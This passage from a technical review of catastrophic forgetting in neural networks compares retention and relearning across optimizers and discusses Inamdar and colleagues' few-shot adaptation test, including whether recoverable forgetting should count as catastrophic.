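The speed-up is the mean of the ratios in individual runs, so it can exceed 1 for momentum even though relearning took longer on average. RMSProp retained the most accuracy, but plain gradient descent had the largest speed-up. The ranking would change if relearning were measured by the number of images needed, because RMSProp needed slightly fewer. Its speed-up is smaller because it learned so quickly the first time.

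Two further measures added to the disagreement. Activation overlap, which measures how much two images activate the same hidden units, was second highest for RMSProp on the digits, although RMSProp did well on retention and relearning. Pairwise interference, which measures how much an update on one image changes the loss on another, agreed better with retention and relearning.

With pictures of clothing instead of digits, every optimizer ended with less than 0.1% accuracy on the first task, and they differed only in relearning. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting retention and relearning together.

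### Recovery from a few examples

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, turn relearning into a standard test. After each task they save the network. To test a saved network on any task, past or future, they take $k$ training examples of that task, make ten gradient steps on them and then measure accuracy on the full test set. With $k=0$ this is the ordinary test. They used five sequences:

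| Sequence | Tasks | Classes per task | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, random groups | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, random groups | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, grouped by broad category | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Digits rotated by a further 20 degrees each time | 20 | 10 | 10% |

They compared naive fine-tuning by plain gradient descent with five methods for reducing forgetting: simple replay, DER++ (which also replays the network's earlier outputs), elastic weight consolidation, A-GEM (which blocks updates that conflict with stored examples) and MER.

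In the ordinary test, the naively fine-tuned network's accuracy on old tasks was often close to chance, while simple replay and DER++ did far better. After adapting on five examples, the naively fine-tuned network recovered most of its earlier accuracy and came close to the replay methods. On some sequences, one or two examples per class made a large difference.

A network with good general features might learn any task from five examples. Inamdar and colleagues therefore also tested adaptation on tasks the network had not yet learned, and found that it helped much less. They conclude that the network was reacquiring old knowledge. The comparison isn't perfect, because most tests on old tasks use networks from late in the sequence, which have had more training. But networks trained with naive fine-tuning got only slightly better at adapting to future tasks as the sequence went on, so the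 extra training probably explains little of the difference.

The result can be reconciled with that of Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, whose probes found almost nothing specific to the old tasks, because the two tests measure different things. A probe discards the old output weights and trains new ones on all the task's images, so a small head start hardly affects its final accuracy. Adaptation uses only five examples, so a head start can matter a great deal. It also keeps the old output weights and can change the backbone, which may still be near a good solution.

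Inamdar and colleagues propose a separate measure for the speed of adaptation. It is the area under the curve of error against number of examples, with the error rescaled to run from 0 at its lowest to 1 at its highest. A smaller area means faster adaptation. By this measure, naive fine-tuning adapted to new tasks faster than the replay methods. But the measure should be reported with the actual accuracies, because rescaling removes the amount of improvement. A network that gains only two points, all from its first example, scores the same as one that gains sixty that way.

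### Whether recoverable forgetting is catastrophic

Inamdar and colleagues consider forgetting catastrophic only if the loss is irrecoverable. They point out that people, too, often need a reminder before they can do something they learned long ago. They argue that if a handful of examples restores performance on a task, a practitioner may not need replay during training.

The dispute is partly about the word "catastrophic". McCloskey and Cohen wrote in 1989 that new training may "drastically disrupt performance on previously learned items", which leaves open whether the performance can return. Their result would hardly count as catastrophic under the stricter definition, since Hetherington and Seidenberg's networks relearned the addition facts quickly.

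The practical objection is harder to answer, because someone who photographs a mug wants to know what it is and doesn't supply five labelled mugs first. Choosing examples from the right old task also identifies the task for the network, which is often the hard part. Kim and colleagues accept that their own main test, which retrains the output layer before testing each task, measures recoverable performance rather than what a deployed model would achieve.

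Inamdar and colleagues adapt the saved network separately for each task before measuring accuracy, so the average over 20 tasks is also an average over 20 different networks. Adapting one network to the mugs could well make it worse at lamps, and the test would not detect this.

The saving over replay may also be small. The paper describes $k$ sometimes as the number of examples per task and sometimes as the number per class. If the count is five per class, covering all of CIFAR-100 takes 500 labelled images, the same number that simple replay stored. A user who keeps those images could replay them during training and get one network that handles every task without being given the task's identity.

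Recovery without old examples would avoid these objections, but it is hard to achieve. Trivedi and Melwani tried to restore the first task by moving the final weights toward its saved solution, and accuracy stayed near chance. Kim and colleagues had more success with a compromise, retraining the output layer once after each task on roughly one stored example per class from all the tasks so far. They then tested the same model on all of those tasks. Average accuracy rose by 23.8 points on a Llama model with a billion weights. That is a useful gain for a deployed system, but well below the 53 to 64 points gained on other models by retraining before each test.

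The ordinary test, which allows every class as an answer, suits a classifier that must label whatever arrives, and for that classifier a score of zero is a complete failure. Accuracy after a few examples suits a device that changes jobs occasionally and can get a few labels each time, such as a sorting machine that goes back to an old product. Relearning speed suits a system that will train on the old task again anyway.

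Probes are most useful for deciding what to repair. If a probe is much more accurate than the network's own output layer, even when both choose among the same classes, retraining the output layer on a small balanced memory is worth trying first. To find out whether the features retain anything learned from the old task, the developer also has to compare the probe with one on a network that never trained on that task.
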